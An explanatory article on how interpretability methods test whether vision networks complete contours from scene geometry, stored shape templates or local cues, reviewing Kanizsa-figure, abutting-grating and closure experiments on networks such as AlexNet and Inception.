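# How interpretability methods test whether vision networks complete contours by scene geometry or by stored shapes

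## Contour completion and the three explanations to be told apart

Contour completion means treating separated edge fragments as one outline, or filling in the missing stretch between them. One of the simplest cases is a black disc behind a grey bar. The bar splits the disc's image into two black pieces, and nothing in the image marks the two stretches of circle that the bar covers, but people still see a single disc. Psychologists call this amodal completion, because part of the completed shape is hidden behind another object. The term goes back to the psychologist Albert Michotte. As Gerbino (2020) recounts in *Amodal Completion Revisited*, he distinguished the parts of a scene that people see with colour, the quality specific to vision, from "amodal" parts, which people perceive as present without seeing their colour.

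A vision network, a program that learns its behaviour from a large collection of images, may also label the barred disc correctly. It could do this in at least three ways.

The network may have learned a geometric regularity, meaning a statistical relation between edges or regions that holds across natural scenes, whatever object they show. The two arcs that run into the top of the bar have the positions and tilts that pieces of one smooth curve usually have, and the network's training images contained many such pairs. Or the network may hold a shape template, a stored pattern of a particular shape or object category, and match the visible pieces to it. It would then need a stored disc and would not use general regularities in how edges run. According to the local-cue account, curved black edges went with the label "disc" during training, so a single curved black edge is enough to produce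 the label, and the network completes nothing. Such a network would give the same answer if the two pieces were scattered across the page.

One system can use both geometric regularities and shape templates, and people seem to. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (Kim, Reif and colleagues, 2019) cites work by Peterson and Gibson, who found that people are more likely to see one of two adjoining regions as the figure, and the other as the background, if its silhouette suggests a common object. The paper also describes an experiment by Zemel and colleagues in which viewers at first treated two small squares in a display as separate things, but treated them as parts of one object after brief training on a zig-zag shape that contained both. So evidence that a network is sensitive to edge geometry does not by itself rule out stored shapes.

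### Good continuation and edges in photographs

In 1923 Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, listed factors that lead people to group elements of a display, including proximity and good continuation, the tendency to join fragments that lie on one smooth curve. Wagemans (2012), a review of a century of this research, describes how Field, Hayes and Hess later isolated good continuation from proximity. They hid a chain of short oriented elements in a random field of similar elements, spaced so that viewers could not use proximity to find the chain. Viewers detected it easily when its elements pointed along the curve, but could not see it when the elements pointed in random directions.

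A network can pick up the same tendency from photographs only if photographs contain the matching regularity. Sigman, Cecchi and colleagues (2001), in *On a common circle*, looked for it in about 4,000 black-and-white pictures. They ran 7-by-7-pixel filters over every picture to find which of 16 edge orientations was strongest at each point, and discarded points where the edge signal was weak. Then, for every combination of two orientations and every displacement of up to 256 pixels horizontally and vertically, they counted how often an edge of one orientation lay at that displacement from an edge of the other. Pairs with the same orientation were the most common and perpendicular pairs the rarest, and edges with the same orientation lay most often end to end on a common line. Edges scattered independently would have given uniform counts.

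These counts mix edges from one contour with edges from unrelated objects. Geisler, Perry and colleagues (2001) included images with labelled contours, so they could measure pairs of edges on the same object boundary. Elder and Goldberg (2002), in *Ecological statistics of Gestalt laws for the perceptual organization of contours*, asked people to trace the contours they saw in photographs. Software matched each tracing to a sequence of short edges detected in the image, and the researchers compared successive edges on a traced contour with randomly chosen pairs.

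Data of this kind yield a likelihood ratio. Describe a pair of edges by the distance *d* between them, the direction *a* of the line that joins them (measured from the first edge), and the difference *o* between their orientations. Then

L(d, a, o) = p(d, a, o | same contour) / p(d, a, o | different contours)

A ratio of 1 means the arrangement is uninformative. By Bayes' rule, the odds that two edges belong to one contour, given their arrangement, are L times the odds before seeing it. In a made-up example, if the odds for a pair picked at random are 1 to 100 and L is 300, the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

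The size of the ratio depends on which pairs of edges one counts. Geisler's group counted any two edges on the same boundary, at any distance. Elder and Goldberg counted only neighbours along the curve, and Wagemans notes that this gives much larger ratios, because neighbouring edges constrain each other more tightly.

Elder and Goldberg tested proximity, good continuation and similarity of brightness, and found the three cues roughly uncorrelated, so one can calculate a ratio for each cue and multiply them as a fair approximation. Proximity was by far the most powerful cue. In their data, the link between neighbouring elements fell off as a power of distance with an exponent of 2.92, or about 7.6-fold for each doubling of the gap. The psychologist Tadasu Oyama had found nearly the same exponent, 2.89, for how people group dots. Sigman's group had found an exponent of only 0.6, a factor of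 about 1.5 per doubling. Wagemans thinks this is lower because that group counted pairs that did not share a contour.

Proximity is a strong grouping cue, so it can confound tests of good continuation. If the aligned fragments in an experiment are also closer together than the misaligned ones, a network that has learned only to group nearby edges will appear to have learned good continuation.

### The co-circularity rule

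When two edges differ in orientation they cannot lie on one straight line, but they can still touch the same circle. Call the tilts of the two edges φ and ψ, and the tilt of the line joining them θ. A line that cuts a circle at two points makes equal and opposite angles with the circle's tangents there, so φ − θ = −(ψ − θ). Rearranged, this is the co-circularity condition:

φ + ψ = 2θ (modulo 180°)

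Angles are taken modulo 180° because an edge rotated by half a turn is the same edge. When the joining line is horizontal, θ is 0, so an edge tilted 20° matches one tilted −20°. The barred disc is an example of this if the disc is 20 centimetres across and the bar, centred on it, is 6.8 centimetres wide. At the top of the disc, the left arc is rising at about 20° where it disappears behind the bar, and the right arc is falling at about 20° where it emerges.

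The condition also determines where the second edge should lie relative to the first. Edges tilted 30° and 70° touch a common circle only if the line between them runs at 50° or 140°. Sigman and colleagues tested this for each difference in orientation and found that the pair counts peaked along the predicted directions. For perpendicular edges, the peaks lay at 45° to either side. This agreement is more impressive than that of a fitted curve because the rule has no free parameters.

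The cause of the pattern is less certain. Sigman's group suggested that it comes from the smoothness of object boundaries, averaged over objects of many sizes. *Is the world full of circles*, a reply to this work, demonstrates that similar statistics can appear even when circles are not very common in scenes, because circular or nearly circular objects skew the counts heavily. This makes geometric regularities slightly harder to distinguish from templates. A relation that a network learns from a minority of round objects counts as a geometric regularity only if the network also applies it to objects that are not round, which has to be tested. *The Effect of Local Orientation Change on the Detection of Contours* also points out that statistics about pairs of edges do not immediately show how longer contours run.

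### Which edges people join

In 1991, Philip Kellman and Thomas Shipley proposed a condition, which they called relatability, to distinguish the edges people connect across a gap from those they don't. Two edges are relatable if their straight extensions meet in the gap and the path from one to the other turns through no more than 90°.

Kellman, Garrigan and Palmer (2010), in *3D and Spatiotemporal Interpolation in Object and Surface Formation*, give a version that is easy to calculate with. Put the end of one edge at the origin, running horizontally into the gap. Let the other edge begin at the point (*x*, *y*) with a tilt of τ. The two are relatable when

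arctan(y/x) ≤ τ ≤ 90°

Below the lower limit, the connecting curve would have to bend one way and then back. Above the upper limit, it would turn too sharply.

In the barred disc, the joining line is turned 20° from the left arc, and the right arc is turned 40° from it. The arcs are relatable because relatability allows any turn from 20° to 90° here. Co-circularity allows only 40°, so relatability is the more permissive rule in this case. If the bar is widened to 16 centimetres, the arcs meet it at about 53° and the turn between them is 106°. They still touch the same circle, so they satisfy co-circularity, but they are no longer relatable because the turn exceeds 90°.

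Two edges are either relatable or not, but the strength of completion varies among relatable edges. Kellman (2003), in *Interpolation processes in the visual perception of objects*, reports that completion is strongest for edges on one straight line and falls almost to nothing at about 90°. According to Kellman and colleagues, measurements by Geisler's group show that two edges on the same contour in natural scenes are relatable far more often than not.

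Van Lier (1999) describes displays by Boselie and Wouterlood in which people fail to join relatable edges, and others in which they join edges that are not relatable. Curvature may account for part of this. Relatability depends only on the position and tilt of each edge where it meets the gap. But in the experiments by Singh and Fulvio that Wagemans reviews, people who extended a contour behind a cover also considered how much its visible part curved. For testing networks, relatability is a good approximation to human behaviour, but probably only an approximation.

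### The Kanizsa figure

The most used stimulus in this field is a figure that the Italian psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa published in the 1950s. Three discs sit at the corners of an imaginary triangle, each with a wedge missing, so that they look like Pac-Man. The straight sides of the wedges line up. People see a bright white triangle on top of three whole discs, although the white inside the triangle is the same as the white outside it. The sides of the triangle are illusory contours, edges that people see where the image has no change of brightness. Four such discs produce a square or rectangle.

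Experimenters like the figure because it can serve as its own control. Rotating each disc in place removes the triangle without changing the amount of black, the number of corners or the distances between discs. Even in the intact figure, the triangle may disappear for a viewer who manages to see three separate Pac-Man shapes, according to Hanover College's teaching page on the illusion. On the local-cue account, a network always processes the image in roughly this way.

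The strength of the illusion is adjustable. If the visible stretches of one side have lengths L₁ and L₂ and the gap between them is *g*, then over a wide range of sizes the strength is proportional to

(L₁ + L₂) / (L₁ + L₂ + g)

as Kellman reports from earlier work with Shipley. With a side of 12 centimetres and discs of radius 3, the ratio is 6/12, or one half. Shrink the discs to radius 2 and it falls to one third. Rounding the sharp corners of the wedges also weakens the contour. A network that completes the figure as people do should respond to these adjustments in the same direction, and an experimenter can vary them in small steps.

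Researchers disagree, even for human vision, about whether results with Kanizsa figures carry over to hidden shapes like the barred disc. Shipley and Kellman (1992), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects and Illusory Figures*, asked people to rate how unified the visible parts of hidden figures looked and how clear the edges of illusory figures looked. They found that the same edge relations governed both, and argued for a single process. Wagemans, however, cites effects of perceived depth that do not fit one common mechanism, though a single flexible mechanism might still explain them. It seems safer to test a network on both kinds of image than to infer one result from the other.

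### Geometry and stored shapes in human vision

Kellman proposed telling the two contributions apart in people by how precisely they can locate a hidden boundary. Someone who sees a helicopter's tail sticking out from behind a building will think of a helicopter, but the tail does not determine where the hidden outline runs. Kellman calls this recognition from partial information, and expected it to give the viewer only a vague idea of the hidden boundary, whereas completion from edge geometry should give a precise one.

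To test this, Kellman's group showed a partly covered shape, flashed a dot on the cover, and asked whether the dot fell inside or outside the hidden outline. They moved the dot from trial to trial to find the two positions that viewers called "outside" about 71% and about 29% of the time. The distance between these positions measures how vague the boundary is. Viewers located the hidden contour precisely and accurately where relatability predicted it, but did far worse where it followed only from the symmetry of the whole figure, even though the experimenters had told one group to complete the figures that way. The experiment compared edge geometry with symmetry, which is not quite the same as a familiar stored shape, so the helicopter case rests partly on extrapolation.

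Gerbino discusses displays that count against template matching as a full account of human completion. Five red squares look separate on their own, but when a suitable covering shape is added next to them, people see them as the visible parts of a capital E. With a different cover, people see the same squares just as effortlessly as parts of an unfamiliar figure. If people simply matched fragments to stored letters, they should find the E without the cover, but in many displays of this type they cannot. Michotte's triangle supports a related point. When viewers lay a pencil over a gap or complication in the middle of a triangle's outline, they see an ordinary complete triangle, even though they know what is under the pencil.

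### The networks

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters over the output of the one before. A unit in an early layer therefore responds to a patch only a few pixels wide, and only units several layers deep receive input from both sides of a wide gap.

Vision transformers instead cut the image into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and convert each patch into a list of numbers. Components called attention heads then move information between patches. For each patch, a head calculates a weight for every patch in the image and adds up their contents in proportion to those weights. Fragments at opposite ends of the image can therefore interact in the first layer, so researchers can test whether a head links patches along a contour.

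A masked-image model is one trained to predict hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. Often more than half of the patches are hidden. The training needs no labels, and most such models are transformers. The task resembles contour completion, but success at it is little evidence of how a network completes contours, since the network could fill a hole in a picture of a bicycle by continuing the edges that reach the hole or by reproducing a wheel from its training images.

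### Probes, attribution and ablation

Each layer of a network represents an image as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can read every one of these numbers, which nobody can do with a brain, but interpreting them is difficult.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. If **h** is the list of activations for an image, the probe calculates **w · h** + *b* and outputs "one contour" when the result is above zero and "separate fragments" when it is below. Researchers fit the weights **w** and the constant *b* on some images and measure accuracy on others. High accuracy means that the layer holds the information in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it, because the researcher adds the probe and later layers may not use whatever it relies on. If aligned fragments are on average closer together in the test images, a probe for alignment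 may also be detecting distance instead. Running the same probe on an untrained network gives a useful baseline.

Feature attribution scores how much each pixel or internal component contributed to an output. One method calculates how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter, and displays the results as a saliency map. Another adds random noise to an image thousands of times and checks which pixels' noise correlates with changes in the output. Both methods measure influence on one particular output, which doesn't show that the network has joined the visible pieces into a contour. Suppose a network's score for "triangle" is 0 with no corners visible, 2 with the left corner, 3 with the right corner and 5 with both. Attribution will credit both corners, even though the network has only added their separate contributions, as the local-cue explanation predicts. A score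 of 9 with both corners would show that their combination matters, but the extra 4 points might come from a threshold late in the network rather than a completed contour. To support contour completion, the extra points should also disappear when the corners no longer line up.

Ablation tests whether completion depends on a particular component of the network. The researcher switches off the component, for instance one attention head, by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and measures which abilities the network loses. If the network loses completion but keeps its other abilities, completion depended on that component. If everything gets worse at once, the damage was probably general, which the researcher can check by removing other components of the same size. If completion survives, the component may still have contributed to it, since another component may perform its function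 once it is removed. Ablation alone also does not reveal what the component computed, because a head that carries a shape template and a head that follows smooth edges could both be indispensable for the same image.

### What each explanation predicts

For that reason, the choice of images matters as much as the method. The table lists four changes an experimenter can make and the result that each explanation, taken alone, predicts. A network that combines edge geometry with stored shapes would fall between the first two columns. "Misaligned" means that the fragments keep their appearance and spacing but no longer lie on a smooth curve. In the row on distant parts, the fragment where the experimenter measures the response stays unchanged. An experimenter can change the training images by removing coherent objects but keeping the way edges run, or by also destroying the relations between edges,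 for example by shuffling pixels. These two changes have different consequences.

| Change | Geometric regularity | Shape template | Local-cue account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shape is new to the network | Completion survives if the edges are arranged as in natural scenes | Completion fails, or drifts towards the nearest stored shape | The answer stays the same if the familiar fragments are present |
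| The fragments are misaligned | Completion breaks down, even for a familiar object | Completion weakens as the match worsens, and may survive small shifts | Little or no change, since each fragment keeps its cue |
| A distant part is moved | The response changes if the move breaks or creates a regular relation between edges or regions | The response changes if the move spoils or improves the match to a stored shape | No change at the untouched fragment |
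| The training images are changed | Completion survives the removal of coherent objects, and disappears when edge relations are destroyed | Completion disappears when the relevant objects are removed | The answer depends only on whether the cue still goes with the right answer in training |

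## Illusory squares in AlexNet: which pixels drive the decision

Rotating each of the four notched discs of a Kanizsa square a few degrees in place, with neighbouring discs turning in opposite directions, makes the square's upright sides seem to bend. Depending on the direction, people see a "fat" square that bulges in the middle or a "thin" one that narrows there. Ringach and Shapley used these figures in 1996 to study human vision. A viewer can tell fat from thin by the bend of the illusory sides or by the tilt of the notches, so the number of correct answers does not show which cue the viewer used.

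Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours*, gave this task to AlexNet, a convolutional network trained to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. They replaced its last layer, which had one output per category, with a single fat-or-thin unit, and trained only the connections into that unit.

The training set had 22,000 images, with sides that leaned between 1 and 44 degrees from vertical. The researchers drew the curved sides as real lines in every image, to give the network the best chance of completing the contour later by teaching it that the space between the discs held useful information. It misclassified 2.7% of 2,128 new images of the same kind. They then tested it on 100,000 noisy images with the lines drawn in and 100,000 without them, setting the contrast in each condition so that it answered about 75% correctly.

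### How a classification image works

The test images were noisy because the method depends on noise. On each trial, the experimenter adds a small random change in brightness to every pixel and records the figure shown, the noise and the answer. Afterwards the experimenter sorts the noise fields into four piles by figure and answer, averages each pile pixel by pixel, and combines the averages:

CI = (μ[fat, "fat"] + μ[thin, "fat"]) − (μ[thin, "thin"] + μ[fat, "thin"])

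Here μ[thin, "fat"] is the average noise on trials with a thin figure and the answer "fat", and CI is the classification image. If a pixel has no effect on the answer, its noise averages to about zero in every pile. If brightening a pixel favours "fat", its value in CI is positive. Two of the piles contain only mistakes, so the task has to be hard enough that some answers are wrong.

In an invented example with three pixels, A and B lie on the discs and C lies in a gap. The noise at each pixel is +1 or −1. The network adds the noise at A and B, then adds 1 if the figure is fat or subtracts 1 if it is thin, and answers "fat" when the total is above zero. C has no effect on the answer. Showing both figures with all eight noise patterns takes 16 trials, and the network gets 12 right.

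| Figure | Answer | Trials | Mean noise at A | Mean noise at B | Mean noise at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | "fat" | 6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Thin | "fat" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Thin | "thin" | 6 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Fat | "thin" | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

For A, the formula gives (1/3 + 1) − (−1/3 − 1), or about 2.7. B gets the same value and C gets zero. A network that used A and C instead would also score 12 out of 16, but its map would have 2.7 at C and zero at B.

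AlexNet's new unit misclassified thin figures as fat much more often than the reverse, because the decision layer added the same constant for every image. Too few fat figures were classified as thin to give a reliable average. Baker and colleagues therefore also correlated the noise at each pixel with the strength of the unit's response before a cut-off turned it into an answer. Adding a constant to the response does not change this correlation. In the invented example, the correlation is 0.58 for A and B and zero for C. For AlexNet, the two kinds of map looked very similar.

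They had first checked the method on plain outlines without discs. The map picked out the curved sides, as it should have.

### Influence on the discs, none in the gaps

With real lines between the discs, both the discs and the lines influenced AlexNet's decision. Without the lines, the discs still had a strong influence, but the researchers found no influence from the gaps. In contrast, Gold, Murray and colleagues (2000) found that noise along the illusory side influenced human viewers, even though the figure itself was blank there. They found the same for sides hidden behind a cover. Their paper, *Deriving behavioural receptive fields for visually completed contours*, introduced the method for this task.

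This favours the local-cue account, because AlexNet could classify the figures by the tilt of the notches and the map shows no sign that it did anything else. But the map does not establish that the network treated each disc separately. The researchers turned all four discs together, so the map could look the same if the network had checked how they fitted together.

The experiment also doesn't test whether the network relies on shape templates, because the test figures had the same outlines as the training figures. A stored pattern of four tilted notches would put all the influence on the discs, which is what the map shows.

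Baker and colleagues suggested that such networks may recognise covered objects from partial information rather than by completing them. In their example, VGG-19, another convolutional network, assigned a probability of 0.777 to "lion" for a lion behind thin cage bars. After they added four wider bars, the probability fell to 0.002, and "lion" became the network's 75th choice. They also acknowledged that networks might complete the shapes of covered objects without forming illusory contours.

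### What an empty gap can hide

The method assumes that the effects of noise at different pixels add up linearly, but AlexNet is not linear, and this affected the maps. In a linear network, noise at a pixel has the same effect whatever figure lies underneath, so the maps with and without lines would have had the same pattern. Instead, pixels in the gap had a detectable influence only when a line was present. Perhaps a real line brings line-sensitive units close to their threshold and the discs alone do not. That would count against filling-in by such units in early layers, but it would not rule out a later layer that detects a bent side from the discs alone. Baker and colleagues acknowledged the problem and reported that preliminary analyses without the linear assumption gave similar results.

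The human maps are also less straightforward than they look. Keane, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Reinterpreting Behavioral Receptive Fields*, had people judge fat and thin rectangles that became visible as ovals passed behind them. Dark ovals make such a rectangle look lighter than its background, and light noise near its sides then favoured the answer "fat". With light ovals the effect reversed. With ovals that were half dark and half light, the rectangle looked neither lighter nor darker, and the noise had no consistent influence. This was true even when the experimenters drew in real white sides, which viewers clearly used, since they needed less contrast to do the task. So the marks in human maps seem to come from the filled-in surface rather than from the contour itself. A network might join the edges without changing the apparent brightness of anything, and its gaps would then stay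 empty. (Two of the researchers, Hongjing Lu and Philip Kellman, also worked on the AlexNet study.)

The method can also miss grouping. Murray, Gold and colleagues (2001), in *Perceptually interpolated contours in shape discrimination*, showed people four L-shaped corners that group into a square but produce no illusory contours. Viewers did not use the full length of the square's sides. People can therefore group fragments into one outline without filling in the gaps.

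Kim and colleagues objected more generally that the title of the AlexNet paper was "too strong", because the method identifies which parts of the image matter but not how the network represents the image. Researchers have to accept this limit when they study people, but they can inspect a network's internal representations. Kim and colleagues also argued that a completed contour need not resemble a faint line in a picture. In the monkey recordings they cite, the first visual area of the cortex did not respond to illusory contours, but the next area did.

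This objection holds against the claim in the title, because a late layer could represent the bent side using input from the discs alone, and the gap pixels would then have no influence. The difference between AlexNet and people in the same task remains, however, and Kim and colleagues concede this. They had studied their own network by comparing its internal responses to whole and broken triangles. They expected that it would not reproduce the human maps either, and suggested that feedback connections or edge detectors at the input might be needed.

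### Adding feedback

AlexNet passes information in one direction, from the image to the answer. Pang, O'May and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours*, built a small network in which information also runs back. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the network uses the prediction errors to adjust its activity over many steps. The activity *e* of layer *n* changes as follows:

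eₙ(t+1) = β·F + λ·D + (1 − β − λ)·eₙ(t) − α·G

F is the input from the layer below and D is the prediction from the layer above. The third term preserves some of the current activity. G is the gradient of layer *n*'s error in predicting the layer below, so subtracting it moves the activity back towards what is in the image. β was usually 0.2, and λ and α were usually both 0.1.

The network first learned to reconstruct small photographs. It then learned to tell real squares from sets of four notched discs turned at random. This training included no images with all four notches facing inwards, which produces the illusion, or all four facing outwards, which does not.

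Networks without feedback gave the inward-facing discs a probability of at most 0.003 of being a square, even when enlarged to have as many parameters as the networks with feedback. With feedback, the probability rose to 0.478 after 100 steps. It also rose to 0.201 for the outward-facing discs, so feedback made the network more likely to answer "square" in general, and only the difference of about 0.28 is evidence of an illusion.

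That difference could still come from the inward-facing corners, which resemble the corners of a real square. Pang and colleagues therefore had the network redraw its input and measured the brightness just inside and just outside the middle of each missing side. The brightness difference was in the direction people report and was 5 to 10 times larger than for the control figures. It was still small, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for a real square.

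Setting λ to zero, which removes the prediction from above, eliminated the effect. Setting α to zero strengthened the brightness difference, which is expected if that term corrects the drawing towards the real image. A network trained only on squares and discs, with no photographs, treated inward- and outward-facing discs alike. That network could easily have stored a square, so a stored square is probably not enough to produce the effect. A larger network, a version of VGG never trained on these figures, also developed the brightness difference with feedback, though it faded after some steps. Both results are consistent with the effect coming from a regularity learned from photographs, but object templates remain possible because the photographs were of objects.

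The control figures do not exclude the less interesting possibility that repeated feedback produces the brightness difference by smearing the discs. When the notches face inwards, the black nearest the middle of the top side lies above it, so darkness spreading from the discs would darken the outside more than the inside. When they face outwards, the nearest black lies equally above and below. Inward-facing notches whose edges do not line up would be a better control, because misalignment would leave the smearing but should remove a completed contour.

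### Illusory contours without feedback

More recently, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reverse-engineering the Kanizsa Illusion*, reported the illusion in vision transformers, which have no feedback connections, so feedback may not be necessary. They used an image-generating model to follow how predictions change from layer to layer.

Kobayashi and Nishida (2026), in *Visualizing Illusory Contours Perceived by Deep Neural Networks*, studied convolutional networks trained to recognise objects. They searched for an input image that would reproduce a network's internal response to an illusory figure, while constraining the pixels where the discs were. When they used the early layers of several networks, illusory shapes appeared in the gaps, which the search could have left blank. No illusory shapes appeared with untrained networks or control images.

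This addresses Kim and colleagues' objection, because it starts from internal activity, and it makes the sweeping title of the 2018 paper hard to defend. But it does not contradict the AlexNet maps, because an early layer's activity may be compatible with a filled-in square even though the later layers use the notches to classify the image. Toosi and Miller (2024) had obtained edge-like patterns from a Kanizsa square by repeatedly sending errors back to the early layers of a network trained for robust classification. There too, the pattern came from a procedure the researchers ran on the network, not from its ordinary pass from image to answer.

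### Abutting gratings

Kanizsa figures always include pieces of the real outline, so a network can succeed by recognising the pieces. To make an abutting grating, which has no such pieces, the experimenter fills a silhouette with thin parallel lines and the background with the same lines shifted by half their spacing. People see an edge where the two sets meet, although the image contains only line ends there.

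In *Abutting Grating Illusion*, Fan and Zeng (2022) converted 160 object silhouettes in this way, using four line directions and six spacings, and tested 109 trained networks on them. Most networks scored about 6.25%, the rate expected from guessing among the 16 categories. A ConvNeXt network recognised about 71% of the plain silhouettes, close to the human average of 75%, but did far worse on the gratings, so its ability to recognise the shapes was evidently not enough when the edges were illusory.

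Only five networks exceeded 20% in any condition. Three of the five were trained with DeepAugment, which distorts the training images. In one of these three, Fan and Zeng found an early filter that responded much more at the ends of lines than along them, like the "end-stopped" cells that many models of human illusory contours rely on. When the line ends were close together, the responses merged into a continuous band along the illusory edge. Such a filter would work for any object, so it is closer to a geometric regularity than to a template. Switching the filter off would test whether the network's better score depends on it.

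Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception*, designed the network ICPNet for these images. They trained it on ordinary handwritten digits and tested it on digits made of gratings. With a line spacing of 6 pixels it reached 98 to 99%, where guessing gives 10%. This was mainly due to adding filters of several sizes at the input, which brought accuracy to 97% or more. Adding feedback had mixed effects at that spacing. It raised accuracy for diagonal lines, for example from 20 to 41% in one direction, but lowered it for horizontal lines from 57 to 50%.

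Accuracy also varied strangely with line spacing, and was high at 6, 10 and 14 pixels but much lower at 8 and 12. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a perceptual bias in the network, but the way the network samples the image may be a simpler explanation. ICPNet's first filters move across the image in steps of two pixels. At spacings of 6, 10 and 14, the lines inside the digit are shifted by 3, 5 or 7 pixels relative to those outside. Because these shifts are odd, the filters land at different positions on the two sets of lines, and may respond differently to the whole digit than to its background. The network could then read the digit without completing any edge. At spacings of 4, 8 and 12, the shift is even and this cue disappears.

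Those spacings are therefore the better test. At a spacing of 4, ICPNet scored 19 to 31% before the researchers also trained it to draw the edges of ordinary digits, and 67 to 81% afterwards. Sampling does not explain this improvement. At a spacing of 12, the network still scored only 28 to 38% after the added training.

### Recognising a famous figure

Today's vision-language models, which answer questions about images, were probably trained on many examples of the Kanizsa triangle and explanations of it. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on new drawings of 25 illusions. Both models reported a triangle in 90 to 100% of trials with control images, whose notches faced outwards, and Sonnet did so more often than for the real illusion. Watanabe attributes this to the models recognising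 the figure, which would be something like a template match. The answer may not have been wrong, though, since the three discs themselves mark the corners of a triangle.

The Ehrenstein figure gave a different result. Its lines point towards a common centre but stop short of it, so people see a bright disc in the middle. When the question gave no hint about the illusion, Sonnet reported the illusory shape 80 to 88 percentage points more often for the real figure than for the control, but Haiku showed no such difference. When the question stated the true answer and then asked how the figure looked, both models showed a difference, of 50 to 99 points. Sonnet's answers to this figure depend on the lines that produce the illusion, but they could also reflect what the model has learned about how people describe such drawings.

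## Broken triangles and occluded shapes: comparing internal representations

If a network completes a triangle that has gaps in its sides, the broken triangle should produce activations much like those of a whole one. The same three corners, turned so that their edges no longer line up, should produce activations less like those of the whole triangle. Kim and colleagues, the critics of the AlexNet study, tested this prediction in a 2019 preprint, published in a journal in 2021. They were looking for closure, the Gestalt psychologists' name for the tendency to see fragments as one complete figure. Their main network was Inception, a convolutional network that had learned, like AlexNet, to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

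### The closure measure

Each test image was 150 pixels square and showed either a complete triangle with 116-pixel sides or only its three corners. In the "aligned" images, the corners kept their original orientation, so their edges pointed along the missing sides. In the "disordered" images, all three corners were rotated in place by the same angle (72, 144, 216 or 288 degrees). The visible edges were 3 to 29 pixels long, leaving gaps of 95% to 50% of each side.

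For each image, the researchers recorded the 2,048 activations in the last layer before Inception's output. They measured how similar two images were by the cosine of the angle between their lists of activations:

s(x, y) = **f**(x) · **f**(y) / (|**f**(x)| |**f**(y)|)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists are proportional, and 0 when they are perpendicular, for example because the images activate entirely different units. Closure for a set of three images is then

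C = s(complete, aligned) − s(complete, disordered)

In an invented example with only two activations, the complete triangle gives (3, 4), the aligned corners give (4, 3) and the disordered corners give (5, 0). The complete triangle's similarity to the aligned corners is 24/25 = 0.96 and its similarity to the disordered corners is 15/25 = 0.60, so C is 0.36. If a second set of images has similarities of 0.70 and 0.74, its C is −0.04, and the average over both sets is 0.16. Kim and colleagues averaged over 768 such sets. An average of zero means that, on average, aligning the corners does not make their activations more similar to those for a complete triangle.

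Aligned corners lie exactly on the lines of the complete triangle, so the two images could be similar only because they share pixels. To prevent this, the researchers always compared the fragments with a complete triangle in a different rotation and position.

The disordered images are also a reasonable control for the local-cue account. Turning each corner by 72 degrees in place produces the same three corners as turning the whole aligned figure by 72 degrees, but in different positions. A network that detected the corners but ignored their positions would not consistently represent the aligned images as closer to a triangle.

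Disordered figures are a poorer control for proximity. With 29-pixel edges, the nearest edge ends on neighbouring corners are 58 pixels apart in an aligned figure, but about 86 or 140 pixels apart in a disordered one, depending on the angle. Proximity alone could therefore also produce a score above zero.

To test the measure on networks where the answer was known, Kim and colleagues trained small networks on the triangle images. They trained some to give the same output for complete and aligned triangles and a different one for disordered corners, and others to tell black backgrounds from white ones. Closure rose steadily in the first group as the visible edges got longer, but the second group showed none at any length. The rise is a little surprising, because the first group had to give the same answer for short and long edges. People also complete a figure more readily when more of its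 outline is visible, so the researchers took a rising curve as the signature of closure. A network could produce that curve by joining the edges or by matching them to a stored triangle, since the training rewarded either.

### Training on damaged images

Inception showed the rising curve. Kim and colleagues then compared its curve with those of four versions of the same network that differed in their training, and the table gives the results. An F value compares the variation a factor explains with the variation left over, and is about 1 when the factor has no effect. A large F for "interaction" here means that the two networks' curves have different slopes. All the differences were significant at p < 0.0001.

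| Version of Inception | Closure | Comparison with the ordinary network | Comparison with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on white noise | None at any edge length | Overall difference F(1, 1188) = 2507; interaction F(5, 1188) = 254 | |
| Trained on shuffled pixels | None | Overall difference F(1, 888) = 1249.6; interaction F(5, 888) = 126.7 | |
| Untrained | Weaker | Interaction F(5, 1188) = 166.9 | t(599) = 19.7 |
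| Trained with shuffled labels | Weaker | Interaction F(5, 1188) = 143.0 | t(599) = 18.5 |

The white-noise set had as many images as the real one, with every pixel chosen at random and every image assigned to an arbitrary category. Noise lacks even the simplest property of photographs, that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. For the second version, the researchers therefore used real photographs but rearranged their pixels systematically. The rearranged images contain the same information, but a convolutional network cannot easily extract it, because its filters detect patterns among neighbouring pixels. Both versions destroy edges and objects together. The results therefore show that closure depends on the training images, but not whether it comes from geometric regularities or shape templates, because a network would lose closure in either case.

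The untrained network had random weights and still showed some closure. A convolutional network combines nearby parts of an image before distant ones, and this alone seems to favour aligned corners slightly. Training on noise removed this effect, so comparing networks trained on noise with those trained on photographs exaggerates how much a network learns from photographs. Compared with the untrained network, which is a fairer baseline, training on photographs still increased closure a good deal. Closure peaked early, after about 20 passes through the training set, a sixth of the training the network needed to reach its best classification performance.

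### What the shuffled labels show

Inception still showed closure when it was trained on photographs with shuffled labels. Shuffling leaves every photograph intact but assigns it to a random category. Inception is large enough to memorise each picture's label, though it then cannot classify new pictures. Because the pictures labelled "dog" no longer have anything in common, storing the shape of a dog does not help the network.

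Kim and colleagues suggest that the network finds regularities in the photographs because it has to compress 67,500 input numbers per image into 2,048 activations. If they are right, this favours geometric regularities over templates of object categories. Stored shapes remain possible, because a network that memorises individual photographs may also store shapes from them.

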